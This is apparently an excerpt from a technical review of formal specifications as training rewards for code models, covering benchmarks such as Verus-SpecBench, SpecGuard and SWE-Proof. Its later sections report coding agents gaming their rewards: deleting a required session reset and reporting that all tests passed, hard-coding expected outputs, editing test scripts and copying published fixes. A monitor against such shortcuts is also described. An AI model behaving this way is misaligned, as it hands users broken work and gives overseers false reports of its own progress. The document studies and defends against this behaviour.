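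SpecRL gives 0 to empty specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and to any answer that changes the program or uses `assume`. Without the rule against empty specifications, `ensures true` would receive 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiles but can't be proved receives only 0.20. A rule that matched only the exact phrases `ensures true` and `requires false` would miss an equivalent condition such as `11 > 10`, which would still receive 0.50.

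In another example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires a matching item to exist whenever the result is true, but it puts no condition on a result of false, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference rejects 2 of 8 impossible pairs. A model trained with a *Re:Form*-style reward added that the result must be true if the first item matches, and its specification rejected 5. That specification was already stronger than the reference, so the reward gave the model no incentive to strengthen it further. The SpecRL model required the result to be true if and only if at least one item matches, and its specification rejected all 8.

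### What the relative gains amount to

Huang and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, starting from *Re:Form*'s fine-tuned models, and tested them on 232 DafnyComp programs. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per program.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | *Re:Form*-style reward | SpecRL | SpecRL's relative gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
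| Programs verified | 11.21% | 14.22% | 16.81% | 49.96% |
| Impossible pairs rejected | 21.35% | 19.98% | 27.00% | 26.46% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 6.47% | 7.76% | 9.05% | 39.9% |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 49.96% and 26.46%, each equal to between 5 and 6 percentage points. The first means the model verified 39 programs instead of 26. Most programs remained unverified, and the specifications still accepted nearly three quarters of the impossible pairs.

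The share of pairs rejected also includes specifications that don't verify, so false specifications can raise it. A false specification can reject many impossible pairs because it may reject the real outputs as well. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share rejected on a single attempt rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but the model verified fewer programs than it had before reinforcement learning. The comparison with the reference is less affected by this problem, and it also favours SpecRL, though by only six programs.

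Each program had about 12 pairs on average, so a specification could reject all of them and still be too weak. The method also works only for specifications that a computer can run. This requirement removed 17% of the training programs that had reached that stage of filtering, because their specifications couldn't be turned into a working check. It also conflicts with a remedy for leaked solutions, which is to write specifications that no program can execute, like the Fibonacci rules in *CLEVER*. Dafny could test the pairs by proof instead, but this took eight times as long on average in a trial on ten programs.

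### Other tests for weak and empty specifications

A proof can cover all inputs instead of a dozen pairs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) tests whether a specification allows only one result for each input. Its tool writes a method that calls the program twice with the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. Since Dafny ignores the code of a called method, the proof can succeed only if the specification alone determines the result.

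If the proof fails, the tool looks for evidence that the specification is loose. It makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on inputs from Hypothesis. One task was to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the specification only required a non-negative answer. The tool replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, which verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

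The tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 specifications automatically, and many earlier labels were wrong. Among the single-method files in one benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one result. Allowing more than one result isn't always a fault, because some tasks have several right answers. For example, if a function may return any position where a number occurs in a list, its specification must allow all of those positions, and this test would count it as weak.

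*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses AI agents to search for weaknesses in specifications. The agents try to write programs that satisfy a specification while doing something the task forbids. In one case, 19 attempts reached the verifier and none exposed a weakness. One passed verification, but it also passed the task's hidden tests, so it was another correct solution.

A contradictory precondition needs a different test, because it makes every postcondition provable. *KaPilot* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes specifications for memory safety in Rust and checks them with Kani, a tool that explores a program's possible executions up to a set limit. Once a specification passes, the system adds a postcondition that is always false and runs Kani again. The second run should fail, because no result can satisfy that postcondition. If it passes, the preconditions have excluded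 every execution that Kani could check.

This test exposed a mistake in a specification for `as_flattened`, a function that joins a list of fixed-size arrays into one list. The documented safety rule applies only to elements that take up no memory. The model wrote a precondition requiring all elements to take up no memory, so for ordinary elements it permitted no inputs and everything verified. The specification still verified with the false postcondition added, so the system had the model rewrite it. DafnyCert does the same with `assert false`, but Silva and colleagues note that a contradictory specification can still pass this test, because Dafny may fail to find the contradiction.

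The test also misses `ensures true`, because adding a false postcondition to that specification makes verification fail, as it should for a good specification. Using GPT-5, KaPilot produced specifications that passed Kani for 48 of 54 functions, but human reviewers judged 17 of the 48 incomplete or vacuous.

### An accurate description of a bug

A specification can pass all of these tests and still describe the wrong behaviour, because SpecRL rewards agreement with the program. Huang and colleagues state that they measure accuracy relative to the program and don't infer intentions that the code doesn't contain.

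Suppose a program should return the largest element of a non-empty array of integers, but it starts its search from 0 instead of the first element. For [−3, −1], it returns 0 instead of −1. SpecRL would record 0 as the real output and might choose −1 as an altered output, and a specification would then earn credit for rejecting the right answer. A specification of the intended behavior would fail verification and earn 0.20. One that defined the result as the larger of 0 and the largest element would earn the full reward. It would also pass DafnyCert's test, because it allows exactly one result for each input.

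A model may still describe what code was meant to do when the code is wrong. *Re:Form* tested its trained model on six small programs with hidden assumptions or bugs. One was meant to return the larger of two numbers but always returned the first. The model wrote that the result must be at least as large as both, and Dafny rejected the program. A developer looking for bugs would want this result, but the training reward would have counted it as a failure. *Re:Form*'s training programs had all passed verification against Claude's specifications, so training did little to encourage specifications that contradict the code.

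Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on a larger scale with C programs from programming competitions. Three models, including GPT-5.5, wrote specifications after receiving a task description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs received a specification that was valid and appeared faithful, according to an automatic classification that agreed moderately well with human reviewers.

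Across the three models, 185 specifications passed verification on a wrong program. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the bug, and 111 copied the code's mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote 6 of the weak specifications and 27 of those that copied the mistake. The 185 are a small share of all the specifications, but a reward for passing verification would have rewarded all of them and none of the 676 that appeared faithful.

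Specifications that copy the code are easier to verify, even when the program is correct. On 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications verified when the models were given only the code, compared with 18.5% when they were also given the task description. One task is to count the cells after n steps in a shape that grows by a ring of cells at each step. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which verified. Given the description too, it defined the count step by step, as the task does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matches this definition. Only the second specification could have exposed a wrong formula, because the first repeats whatever formula the program uses.

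KaPilot addresses this by hiding the function's code from the model that writes the specification and using the documentation instead. That suits memory safety, because Rust's documentation often lists the conditions for using a function safely. Specifying ordinary behaviour this way is harder. When Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the models only the description and the function's inputs and outputs, 9.3% of the specifications verified, partly because the models couldn't write invariants for loops they hadn't seen. A developer could have a model write the preconditions and postconditions from the description, then show it the code only for the invariants. In a similar two-stage experiment, however, the second stage could still change the conditions, and splitting the work alone made almost no difference on wrong programs.

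Specifications written by models do find some real bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight bugs collected from large Java projects.

An accurate description of existing code is still useful if someone trusts that code. It can also help a reviewer, who might spot a bug more easily in the description "the larger of 0 and the largest element" than in a loop with the wrong starting value. But a reward for faithful specifications needs evidence from outside the program of what it was meant to do, such as the written task that Agarwal and colleagues judge specifications against.

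## Verus-SpecBench: turning a written task into a formal specification

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released Verus-SpecBench, which tests whether a model can turn a task written in English into a faithful specification. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model receives the problem statement and fixed data types, and it fills in two functions rather than writing a program that solves the task. `pre_spec` should return true for every valid input, and `post_spec` should return true for every correct output. The model works in Verus-SpecGym, an environment where it can run Verus, read its documentation and revise its answer.

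### Running a specification on known cases

Agarwal and colleagues score a specification by testing it on cases where the right verdict is known. A Verus specification is a formula that is normally used only for proofs, so they extended a Verus feature that compiles such formulas into ordinary Rust code. For example, a condition on every position in a list becomes a loop over those positions. For each case, the evaluator first has Verus try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator runs the compiled version. Only formulas with finite ranges compile, but this seems to exclude few tasks, since at least one model passed every case on 86% of them.

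Each task has four sets of test cases, with an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The specification has to accept every valid input and correct output and reject every invalid input and wrong output. The model fails the task if its specification gets a single case wrong. It is given only three of the cases, all of which the specification should accept.

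A contest's official tests supply only valid inputs and right outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from Codeforces "hacks", in which a competitor submits an input meant to break someone else's program. If Codeforces finds that the input violates the problem's rules, the benchmark includes it as an invalid input. Otherwise, the benchmark includes it as a valid input and labels the attacked program's output right or wrong. Many of the wrong outputs are therefore mistakes that competitors' programs made.

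### Four faulty specifications of a search

The paper illustrates the four sets with a simple task. Given a sorted list and a number k, a program must return the first position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k isn't there. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the answer is 1. Each of the four specifications below has one fault. The last column shows what would happen if the specification determined a reward.

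| Fault | Case that exposes it | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each element to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A program that returns any position of k passes |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts [3, 2, 3] | A correct binary search fails |
| The postcondition requires k to be at the returned position | It rejects −1 for k = 24 | Every program fails |
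| The postcondition accepts any position of k | It accepts 3 for k = 20 | A program that returns any position of k passes |

The first and last faults let the same wrong program through, because in a list without repeats any position of k is also the first. The second fault rejects good programs such as binary search, which relies on the list's order to skip most of it. When the paper's binary search looks for 2 in [3, 2, 3], it finds 2 in the middle, continues left in case there is an earlier copy, and returns −1. A slower search that reads the list from the start would still verify, so GRPO would favour it over the binary search.

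### What the models got right and wrong

Each model had one attempt per task, with limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes. In the last column, a specification counts as a success if it accepts everything it should, even if it also accepts things it should reject.

| Model | All four sets | Valid inputs and right outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
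| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The hacks account for most of the difference between the columns. Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 19 points higher and looked almost as good as Gemini. In one problem, the program has to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a function for comparing two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle. One hack exposed this with a 9-by-15 rectangle, which has a ratio of 17.07, when the sticks could also form a square, which has a ratio of 16.

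The scores also depend on how well a model can write valid Verus. Of GPT-5.3 Codex's 245 failures, 54 were specifications that didn't compile, and compilation errors account for much of the open models' poor results. GPT-5.3 Codex was also inconsistent, solving 75.6% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 34.8% in all three.

Agarwal and colleagues sort the more interesting failures into three kinds. In the first, the specification omits a condition on the input. Problem 1028C gives n rectangles, guarantees that some n − 1 of them share a point, and asks for such a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates but left out the guarantee, so they accept three rectangles of which no two share a point. This input has no right answer, so no program could be verified even with a perfect postcondition.

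Other specifications accept wrong outputs. Problem 1051B asks for the whole numbers from l to r to be split into pairs, where the two numbers in a pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. A program could pair the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. The problem guarantees that r − l is odd, so every pair would have an odd sum and contain exactly one even number, which satisfies the specification. But for the numbers 3 to 6, the program would return (3, 6) and (4, 5), and 3 divides both 3 and 6. Two of the hacks contain exactly these pairs.

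The third kind rejects correct outputs. Problem 2074D asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie in at least one of several circles centred on the horizontal axis. Gemini's specification cut the circles into horizontal strips, then sorted, merged and added them. A bug made it reject 13, the correct answer for five identical circles of radius 2. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler calculation that takes the tallest circle at each horizontal position. Both specifications are in effect second solutions to the problem, so they can have the same kinds of bugs as any other program.

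A language model was a poor substitute for running the specifications. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications that compiled (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every case. Using it as a filter would still have lowered the share of faulty specifications from 36% to 14%.

### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

In 2025, writing the proof was harder than writing the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 189 hand-curated tasks in Lean. It reports that OpenAI's o3, with one attempt at each, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a faithful specification for 52.3% and a proof for 4.9%. The first version of the paper, *Verina* (2025), reports that up to 64 rounds of revision raised the proof rate to 22.2%.

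Those proof rates are out of date, and the best systems now rarely fail on short tasks with a given specification. By December 2025, a prover from the company Harmonic had settled 183 of the 189 statements, according to Shanker (2025), *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports 100% for that company's prover.

Verus-SpecBench offers some evidence that models understand tasks they can't specify. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems in which every input has only one right output and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. Part of this gap must come from the language, since models have seen far more Python than Verus.

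Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) test this more directly, and with newer models, in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model first writes a specification from the task description, and the system then freezes it. The model can revise its code and loop invariants but can't weaken the specification to make the proof easier. A task counts as a full success if the program verifies and the specification covers every item on a hand-written list of requirements, which the model never sees.

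On average, the four models' programs verified on 71% of the tasks, but only about 44% were full successes. The best overall results came from Claude Sonnet 5 with a method that lists the requirements before formalising them and uses the verifier's errors to repair the code:

| Claude Sonnet 5 | C | Java | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program verifies against the model's own specification | 77% | 97% | 97% | 90% |
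| Program verifies and the specification covers every requirement | 31% | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Program verifies when the model receives a reference specification | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model almost always succeeds when given a reference specification, but averages 65.5% when it writes its own. Most of the loss comes from incomplete specifications, not failed proofs. For short tasks and a strong model, writing the specification now seems to be the bottleneck.

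The size of the gap is less certain, because the scoring is strict. Some required items are details that the task description leaves implicit. In one Rust task, removing the last element of a list, the model wrote a single equation setting the new list equal to the old one without its last element. That should determine both the length and the contents, but the scorer gave credit for only two of three items. When the model stated the length and the contents separately, it got credit for all three.

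Repairing the code without improving the specifications raised the verification rate from 71% to 80%, but full successes rose only from about 44% to 47%. With more careful specifications as well, the verification rate was 76% and full successes reached 49%, so a developer who compared only verification rates would choose the method with fewer full successes.

Full success would need a change before it could serve as a reward. Qian and colleagues count a requirement as covered if some subset of the model's clauses covers it, so adding a clause can never lower the score. A model could write every required clause, add `requires false`, and then verify any program. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't rule out specifications that are too restrictive.

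### What human-written specifications cost

*CLEVER*'s annotators needed 40 minutes per specification. At that rate, specifying the 581 tasks in Verus-SpecBench would take about 390 hours, or ten working weeks, and probably longer because contest problems are usually harder to specify than *CLEVER*'s short functions. Each model's budget for the whole benchmark was at most about $1,450.

The result would still contain mistakes. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, checked 50 Dafny programs with expert-written specifications. An earlier review had found that five of the specifications (10%) were wrong, and Zeng, Che and colleagues found nine more examples with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. They could repair only 8 of the 14. Harmonic's prover found similar problems in VERINA, where 23 of the 189 statements were false.

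Verus-SpecBench still depended on human work, but it reused work that people had already done. Contest organisers had written the tests and the programs that check inputs and answers, and competitors had found inputs that break plausible solutions. An ordinary software project has few of these resources.

The problem statements are also unusually detailed. They give the range of every number, the output format, and example inputs and outputs. A request such as "let users export their data" gives none of this, and the person asking may not have decided what should happen to deleted records, for example. A score of 77.8% on contest problems is therefore an optimistic estimate for ordinary software, even before accounting for the difficulty of working in a large repository.

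### Doing without an expert's reference

VeriEquivBench avoids both expert references and hacks by comparing a model's specification with the model's own program. Dafny has to prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification allows only the result the program returns. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only `max >= a`. For a = 2 and b = 5, the specification allows 3 while the program returns 5, so the second proof fails. Like DafnyCert's test, this comparison shows whether the specification determines the result.

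Zeng and colleagues tried this on new problems that a model had composed. The best model, GPT-5, produced a matching program and specification for only 2.65% of the problems, with four attempts at each. These are 2025 models, and most of their failures were failed proofs, so current ones would probably do much better. The more lasting finding is that many of the successes were simplified programs, with specifications to match, that didn't do what the task asked.

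Used as a reward, the equivalence score would encourage programs and specifications that match each other but not the task. For example, a program that returns 0 perfectly matches the specification `ensures r == 0`, whatever the task was. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step in which one model translates the specification into English and another compares the translation with the task.

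Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested that kind of comparison on its own. Their translator never sees the task, so it can't fill in what the specification leaves out. For example, one task was to remove the first element of an array, and the specification was:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The translator wrote that the result contains all elements except the last. The second model then detected that the wrong element was missing, an error that is much easier to see in English than in the formula.

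The Dafny part of their benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of task and specification, and the program verifies in every one. The two-step method scored 93.1%, averaged over faithful and mismatched pairs. A single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% with the same hints about what to look for. When the translator could see the task, the share of mismatches the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across the benchmark's four languages.

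The translation seems unnecessary when the judge is strong enough. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% on the Dafny pairs in a single step with the hints, and 95.3% with a version of the two-step method. The translation may still help users who can't read Dafny, because they can check a sentence instead.

### When the specification and the code share a misreading

If a model misunderstands a task, it can write a wrong program and a specification that matches it, so a proof won't reveal the mistake. This happened with a VeriEquivBench problem that asked for the number of ways to arrange n players in a tournament bracket. The model's program returned 2^(n−1), which is the number of possible outcomes of the n − 1 matches in a fixed bracket, and its specification described this calculation exactly. The program also passed 85% of the tests that a model had written. Only the comparison with the original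 task revealed the mistake.

Verification still helps when a model writes both the specification and the program, because many errors come from programs that don't do what the model intended. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a fifth of its programs don't do what it intended. Without verification, 280 of the programs are wrong. If the model formalises its own reading perfectly and the verifier makes no mistakes, 800 programs pass and 80 of those are wrong. Verification lowers the error rate from 28% to 10%, but can't lower it further because the remaining errors come from misread tasks.

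A second model could write the specification from its own reading of the task. Suppose it also misreads 100 tasks, but makes the same mistake as the first model on only 30 of them, and its other misreadings always lead to a rejection. Then 688 programs pass and 24 of those are wrong, an error rate of 3.5%. However, 56 correct programs fail because only the second model misread the task. The second model helps less if both models often misread the same tasks in the same way, and the repeat of the missile-defence experiment suggests that ambiguous wording makes such shared misreadings fairly common.

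Showing the code to whoever writes the specification weakens this protection. Wang and colleagues had models write specifications for C programs that might be wrong, and also let the models revise them using the verifier's results. For correct programs, revision raised the number of GPT-5.5's specifications that verified from 110 to 166. For wrong programs, the number that appeared faithful fell slightly, from 256 to 251. They also found that formal specifications were worse at predicting whether a program met its task than having a model reason about the code in English.

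The danger is greater in training, because if the model being trained writes both the specification and the code and is rewarded when they match, GRPO will favour whichever reading of the task is easiest to implement and prove, even a wrong one. Freezing the specification doesn't prevent this, because the misreading is already in it. It would be safer to have a different model write the specifications before training begins and to test them on cases that neither model wrote.

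### Testing specifications on examples

The tests in Verus-SpecBench can miss rare errors, just like the example tests that specifications are meant to replace. The median task has 29 wrong outputs. If a specification mistakenly accepts one in a thousand wrong outputs, 29 independent cases would miss the flaw about 97% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a few dozen cases in each set catch nearly all the faulty specifications that the full sets catch. Using smaller sets would therefore keep costs down, but the calculation doesn't cover faults that the full sets miss. A sceptic could also ask why a developer with all these cases shouldn't use them to test the programs directly.

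The best reply is that examples are better at testing a specification than at testing a program. Suppose a search program fails only on lists with more than 100,000 elements. Tests with short lists will never reveal this. The specification "the first position of k" uses the same formula for lists of every length, so short lists are enough to show whether the formula is right. The proof must then cover the long lists too, so the faulty program fails. Mistakes in a formula also tend to affect many inputs. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex's condition for the number pairs is wrong whenever two numbers share an odd divisor.

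This reply works less well for specifications that calculate the answer, like the ones for counting points in circles. A calculation can have a bug that affects only rare inputs, and examples are no better at finding such a bug in a specification than in an ordinary program. Specifications that state conditions on the answer are therefore preferable when the task allows them.

Developers can also add cases during training by regularly running verified programs on any independent tests they have. If a verified program gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes a new case the specification must reject, much as a successful hack on Codeforces becomes a new test.

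## Real repository tasks: what can be specified and what still needs a reviewer

Contest problems have precise statements and carefully checked tests. A task from a real software project usually consists of a bug report, a large codebase and the tests that a developer wrote alongside the fix, and these don't always agree. In a discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

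If the description and the tests contradict each other, an agent can earn the reward only by departing from the description. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) describe a task that asked for code to reset a user's session identifier, a defence against hijacked logins. They altered a test to contradict this requirement, and the agent deleted the reset and reported that all tests passed. Their tool, also called SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work.

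### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

SpecGuard runs a language model as three separate agents:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for any input.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean, recording each tested scenario and the result the test demands.
3. The last works out which input to the function corresponds to each scenario. Lean then compares the function's output with the demanded result.

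One task concerns Django, a Python web framework, which should write years with four digits. The specification pads any year with zeros to four digits, so year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test demands "001". Lean can therefore prove

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

which means that no program f satisfies both the specification and the tests. The proof is a short calculation. The hard part is making the specification, the translated tests and the connection between them faithful, and Lean can't check that.

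Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. They also ran SpecGuard on the unaltered tasks to count false alarms. When SpecGuard detects a conflict but doesn't certify it, the evidence comes from running the specification rather than from a complete proof.

| Model | Detected | Certified by proof | Inconclusive | Missed | False alarms |
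|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 34.9% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 25.2% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 33.0% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the tasks directly, by a majority vote of five answers. It detected 60.2% of the conflicts, slightly more than SpecGuard did with the same model, and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unaltered tasks. But it labeled the other 39.8% of the altered tasks conflict-free, while SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" for most of those it didn't detect. A developer who held back SpecGuard's inconclusive tasks along with the detected conflicts would stop about 92% of the altered tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones.

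Conflicts are probably much rarer in ordinary training data than in this experiment. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard would give about 29 correct warnings and 57 false ones, and the direct judge about 30 correct and 22 false. Some of the warnings on unaltered tasks may point to real faults in their tests.

An annotator with professional experience in Lean audited 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one spurious case, the altered test required an error when saving a figure, although the save should succeed. SpecGuard correctly reported a conflict, but the code connecting the specification to the test returned "fails" regardless of what the test required, so Lean would have accepted the same proof for any test.

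The connection between the specification and the codebase was also the most common source of wrong verdicts. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of these and attributed 69% to the connection and 20% to the specification. On VERINA's short standalone tasks, 180 of 187 generated specifications were provably equivalent to the human-written ones, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in relating a specification to a large codebase. Detection rose by 17 to 25 percentage points when the agent translating the tests saw both the original and the altered version, though a developer who still had the originals would already know what had changed.

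The researchers also collected 22 conflicts that people had reported in real projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 9 of them, 8 with a proof. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on 12.

### Why effects and concurrency are harder to specify

SpecGuard's specification is a function from an input to an output, which suits tasks such as formatting a date. It doesn't suit tasks where the important result is a side effect, such as deleting a file, because two programs can return the same value while only one of them deletes the file.

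A specification can represent some effects by including the system's state in its input and output. This worked well for the 18 tasks that depend on a sequence of state changes, where SpecGuard certified a conflict in 68.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model has to describe every part of the state that matters. When a test relied on data stored in the repository, SpecGuard certified a conflict in only 25.0% of runs and gave a wrong verdict in 27.4%.

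A concurrent program can produce different results from the same input, depending on the order in which its parts run. A function that computes one expected output can't describe this behavior. The specification has to define which results are acceptable for every possible order, and the proof has to cover all of those orders.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description didn't determine the behaviour that the altered check tested. In one, the bug report concerned the dimensions of stacked matrices, while the altered check concerned a matrix product. SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive" for that task, but across all 51 it certified a conflict in 32.0% of runs. Those verdicts were correct, because the researchers had altered the tests, but the agent must have inferred the expected behaviour from something other than the report. It presumably relied on the existing code, which may contain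 bugs.

### Specifications for 500 real bug fixes

*SWE-Proof* tests whether formal specifications help an agent fix real bugs. The researchers used AI agents to write specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in each of three verification systems. To keep the proofs manageable, they modelled only the functions that a fix changes. They described each unchanged function with an axiom, which is a statement that the proof assumes. They tested the axioms by running the real functions, and they required each specification to reject the original buggy code.

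Each proof covers a translation of the fix into the verifier's language. Tests and AI reviewers check whether the translation matches the Python code that developers would run, so that match is not formally proved.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. They found such inputs for 134 of the 425 passing patches, or nearly a third, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. The paper gives the share as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8% is the share of all the tasks. Some of these patches may still be correct, because a bug report can leave some behaviour open and the developers' fix is only one way of settling it.

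The table shows how often the model passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help, averaged over the three verification systems where they apply.

| What the model had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The bug report and repository | 85.0% |
| A verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| A list of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The benchmark's formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |
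| The benchmark's specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The model benefited from being given a correct specification but not from writing its own. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by AI reviewers. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour.

The agents that wrote the benchmark's specifications could see the correct fix and the hidden tests, an advantage an ordinary developer wouldn't have. One bug report for the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposed limiting a threshold to at most 1, but the developers' fix set it to infinity. The hidden test required infinity, so a specification that matched the test had to reveal that value. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from knowing exactly what to build, which a description in English can also convey.

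Formal notation lets a machine check the result. When success also required a proof against the supplied formal specification and a matching patch, the score fell by only 0.9 points. With the English specification, the score fell by 17.8 points when AI auditors checked the patches. The paper concludes that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests, but the auditors looked for any difference from the developers' fix, while a proof covers only what the specification states.

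The researchers also tried to specify 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has much larger patches. They couldn't specify 22 of them in any of the three systems. Sixteen of these tasks only move or rename code, such as changing a browser command from `buffer` to `tab_select`. The other six change how a function is called, how it stores data internally, or an effect outside the values it computes. Since the old and new code compute the same values, a specification of those values can't distinguish them. An ordinary test can check that the new name works, so replacing every test with a specification would weaken some checks.

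### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

Faulty tests can also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing most of the problem's tests and the script that ran them, so it could hard-code the expected outputs or edit the files. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

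The study tested three commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, using models from 2025. On the 145 well-posed problems, Codex hard-coded answers once, Claude Code did so three times, and Gemini CLI edited the test script once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but on some of them a program written without cheating had almost no chance of passing.

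The held-out tests were good at exposing hard-coded answers. No program with hard-coded answers passed them on a well-posed problem. They were less reliable in two other situations:

- Claude Code wrote three programs that passed every test, including the held-out ones, without solving the general problem. Programs of this kind may, for example, search exhaustively on small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones.
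- Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Four of them were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

Checking a property on fresh inputs should expose hard-coded answers, because the agent can't know the inputs in advance. A program that works only on small inputs could still pass if the generator rarely produces large ones. A proof that the program meets a faithful specification would rule that out. But a property or specification gives no protection if the agent can edit it, so the training system has to keep the original where the agent can't change it.

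### Correct patches that the agent did not work out

An agent can also submit a correct program that it found rather than wrote. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that one of its models retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of its attempts at repository tasks. These attempts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts.

A copied fix that is correct would pass both property tests and proof checks. A user might be happy with it, but rewarding it in training teaches the model to look for published answers, which new tasks don't have.

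The team therefore added a monitor that reads each attempt's commands, network requests and file edits. It penalises patterns such as searching for the original fix. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table gives average results on three SWE-bench benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
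| Passed the tests with no monitored shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests using a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell even though the model solved more tasks legitimately. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that took shortcuts.

The paper's introduction attributes this improvement to both the monitor and a filter for badly specified tasks, but the comparison is between runs with and without the monitor. The monitor also determines which solutions count as hacked, so the 0.56% excludes any shortcuts it misses.

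The filter has a similar purpose to SpecGuard. An AI agent reads each task and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the best version's judgments that the tests matched. That version also found 87% of the tasks that the annotators considered well matched. Training on filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

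Stronger checks alone would therefore leave a serious gap, because they can show that a program is right but not that the agent reached it in a way worth reinforcing. The monitor alone would also leave a gap, since it can miss an honest but wrong program that passes weak tests.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

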